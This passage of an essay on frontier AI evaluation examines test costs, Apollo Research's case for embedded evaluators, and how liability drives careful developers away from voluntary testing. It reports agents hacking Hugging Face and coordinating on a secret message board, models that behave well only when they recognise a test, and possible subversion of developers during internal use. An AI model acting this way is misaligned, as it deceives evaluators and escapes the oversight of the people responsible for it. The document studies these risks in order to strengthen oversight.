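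One frontier developer told Canal that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper for the evaluator, but it would shift the risk onto the owners of the computers the model attacked.

These sums are small compared with the harm a serious cyberattack can do, so the tests may well be worth their cost to society. But a small evaluator would still struggle to afford them, and the threat of liability does not provide the money. A developer could easily pay for the tests, or a government could share with evaluators flaws that its own agencies had found.

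### Dangers that arise before the final version

A test of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this point with an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. The most capable model involved was not yet public when the breach came to light in July. Apollo concludes that tests of the final version could not have caught a problem that arose so much earlier.

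The incident supports one of Apollo's three general objections. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a developer uses a model internally, for instance if the model corrupts the training of its successor. Apollo also points out that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. An evaluator that tests only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors every place where its agents work, or how it responds to an alarm.

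The third objection is that models increasingly recognize tests. Apollo Research warned in May that a deceptive model could behave well when it noticed a test and differently once in use, and it found more test awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Suppose a model misbehaves in five percent of real tasks, but recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. An evaluator that runs 200 tests will see about one case of misbehavior instead of ten. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be far too low.

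Apollo has a stake in this argument, because it wants to work inside developers and has begun to do so, but its point about timing is strong. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, told Axios that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, even an evaluator with a perfect veto over release could not prevent some harms, because they can occur before release.

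### What evaluators can find from the inside

Embedded evaluators can answer the objection about timing. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the model's reasoning. Studying internal use also helps with models that recognize tests, because the evaluators can see what a model did during real work.

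Someone still has to find the relevant cases. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to claim, among other things, that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Suppose the developer's agents completed ten million tasks and attempted subversion in 20 of them. If the evaluators read a random one percent of the records, or 100,000 tasks, they would have an 18 percent chance of reading at least one of the 20. For a 90 percent chance, they would have to read about 11 percent, or 1.1 million tasks. Six people cannot read that many, so they must rely on automated monitors, probably the developer's own, and check how often the monitors miss an attempt.

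Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that its limited scope falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it could not examine. Apollo concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

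A large developer can afford the labor. Six people working for four months is two person-years, which might cost $1 million at $500,000 per person per year. The supply of specialists is a tighter limit, since permanent teams of six at each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would need 54 of them. Apollo Research suggests that an outside group can apply its expertise on AI scheming at several developers, although each developer knows its own training runs better than any outsider could. Sharing that expertise would lower the cost for everyone, but Apollo adds that it works only if such reviews become normal practice instead of a favor from one cooperative company.

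### How liability could drive careful developers away

If evaluators were liable for missed dangers, they might raise their fees to cover the cost. Hamdani warned in 2003 that this can drive away honest clients instead of wrongdoers, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose ten developers seek testing and two of them have dangerous models, each of which exposes the evaluator to an expected liability of $50 million. An evaluator that cannot tell which two are dangerous must add $10 million to every fee to cover the $100 million total. If testing is voluntary and a favorable report is worth only $3 million to a careful developer, all eight careful developers leave. The evaluator must then charge each of the two remaining clients $50 million.

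Hamdani's analysis, as Langenbucher summarizes it, allows for three outcomes, depending on how much the report is worth to developers. If it is worth more than $50 million to the dangerous developers, they stay, and liability has removed only the careful clients. If it is worth less, they leave too and the market collapses. If the report had been worth more than $10 million to every developer from the start, nobody would have left. In frontier testing, collapse seems more likely than a market of only dangerous developers, because customers would soon learn to distrust a report that no careful developer wanted.

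The example also assumes that developers know whether their models are dangerous. Clients who commit fraud usually know it, but an AI developer may be unsure. If none of the ten could tell whether its model was dangerous, and each valued the report at $3 million, all ten would leave at once.

Compulsory testing keeps the careful developers in the market if their business is worth more than the $10 million fee. These eight developers then pay $80 million of the $100 million cost created by the two dangerous ones. The fee is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $5 billion. A law that covered small companies would be riskier. If four careful developers gave up their models because of the fee, the remaining six developers would have to pay almost $17 million each, which might drive out more. The fee would also do little to deter the dangerous developers,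 who would each pay $10 million instead of the $50 million their model costs the evaluator, so the evaluator would still have to find the danger and refuse approval.

Better detection attacks the problem directly, and Hamdani accepts that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients more closely. Call *d* the share of dangerous models that the evaluator finds and refuses, and *c* the extra cost of testing each developer, in millions of dollars. Under a negligence rule, a careful evaluator pays for a missed danger only if the court wrongly blames it. Call the chance of that mistake *e*. The fee then rises by:

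increase in each fee = 10 × (1 − *d*) × *e* + *c*

Strict liability is the case in which *e* equals 1, because care is no defense. Careful developers stay in a voluntary market if the increase is no more than $3 million:

| Liability rule and quality of testing | *d* | *c* | *e* | Increase in each fee | Do careful developers stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no detection | 0 | 0 | 1 | $10 million | No |
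| Strict liability, weak test | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | $6 million | No |
| Strict liability, strong test | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | $2 million | Yes |
| Negligence, weak test, accurate court | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | $1 million | Yes |
| Negligence, weak test, court often mistaken | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | $4 million | No |

A negligence rule therefore works well only if courts can recognize reasonable care. Langenbucher reports that Hamdani considered negligence the best rule where regulators are perfectly informed, but nobody is perfectly informed about frontier AI. As long as evaluators and courts lack a settled standard, *e* may be high enough to drive careful developers away under negligence too. A law that listed the tests an evaluator must run would lower *e*, but evaluators might then run only those tests, even when they suspected a danger the tests didn't cover.

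The formula leaves out false alarms, which would make testing less attractive to careful developers. It also assumes the evaluator can pay for all the damage. Suppose the expected liability of $50 million comes from a five percent chance of $1 billion in damage. An evaluator with $5.4 million, as METR had in 2024, can lose no more than that, so it expects to lose $270,000 for each dangerous model and needs to add only $54,000 to each of the ten fees. The careful developers would stay, but the evaluator would have little financial reason to look for the danger. If the law required the evaluator to carry insurance for the full $1 billion, an insurer that also could not tell the developers apart would charge enough to bring back the $10 million increase.
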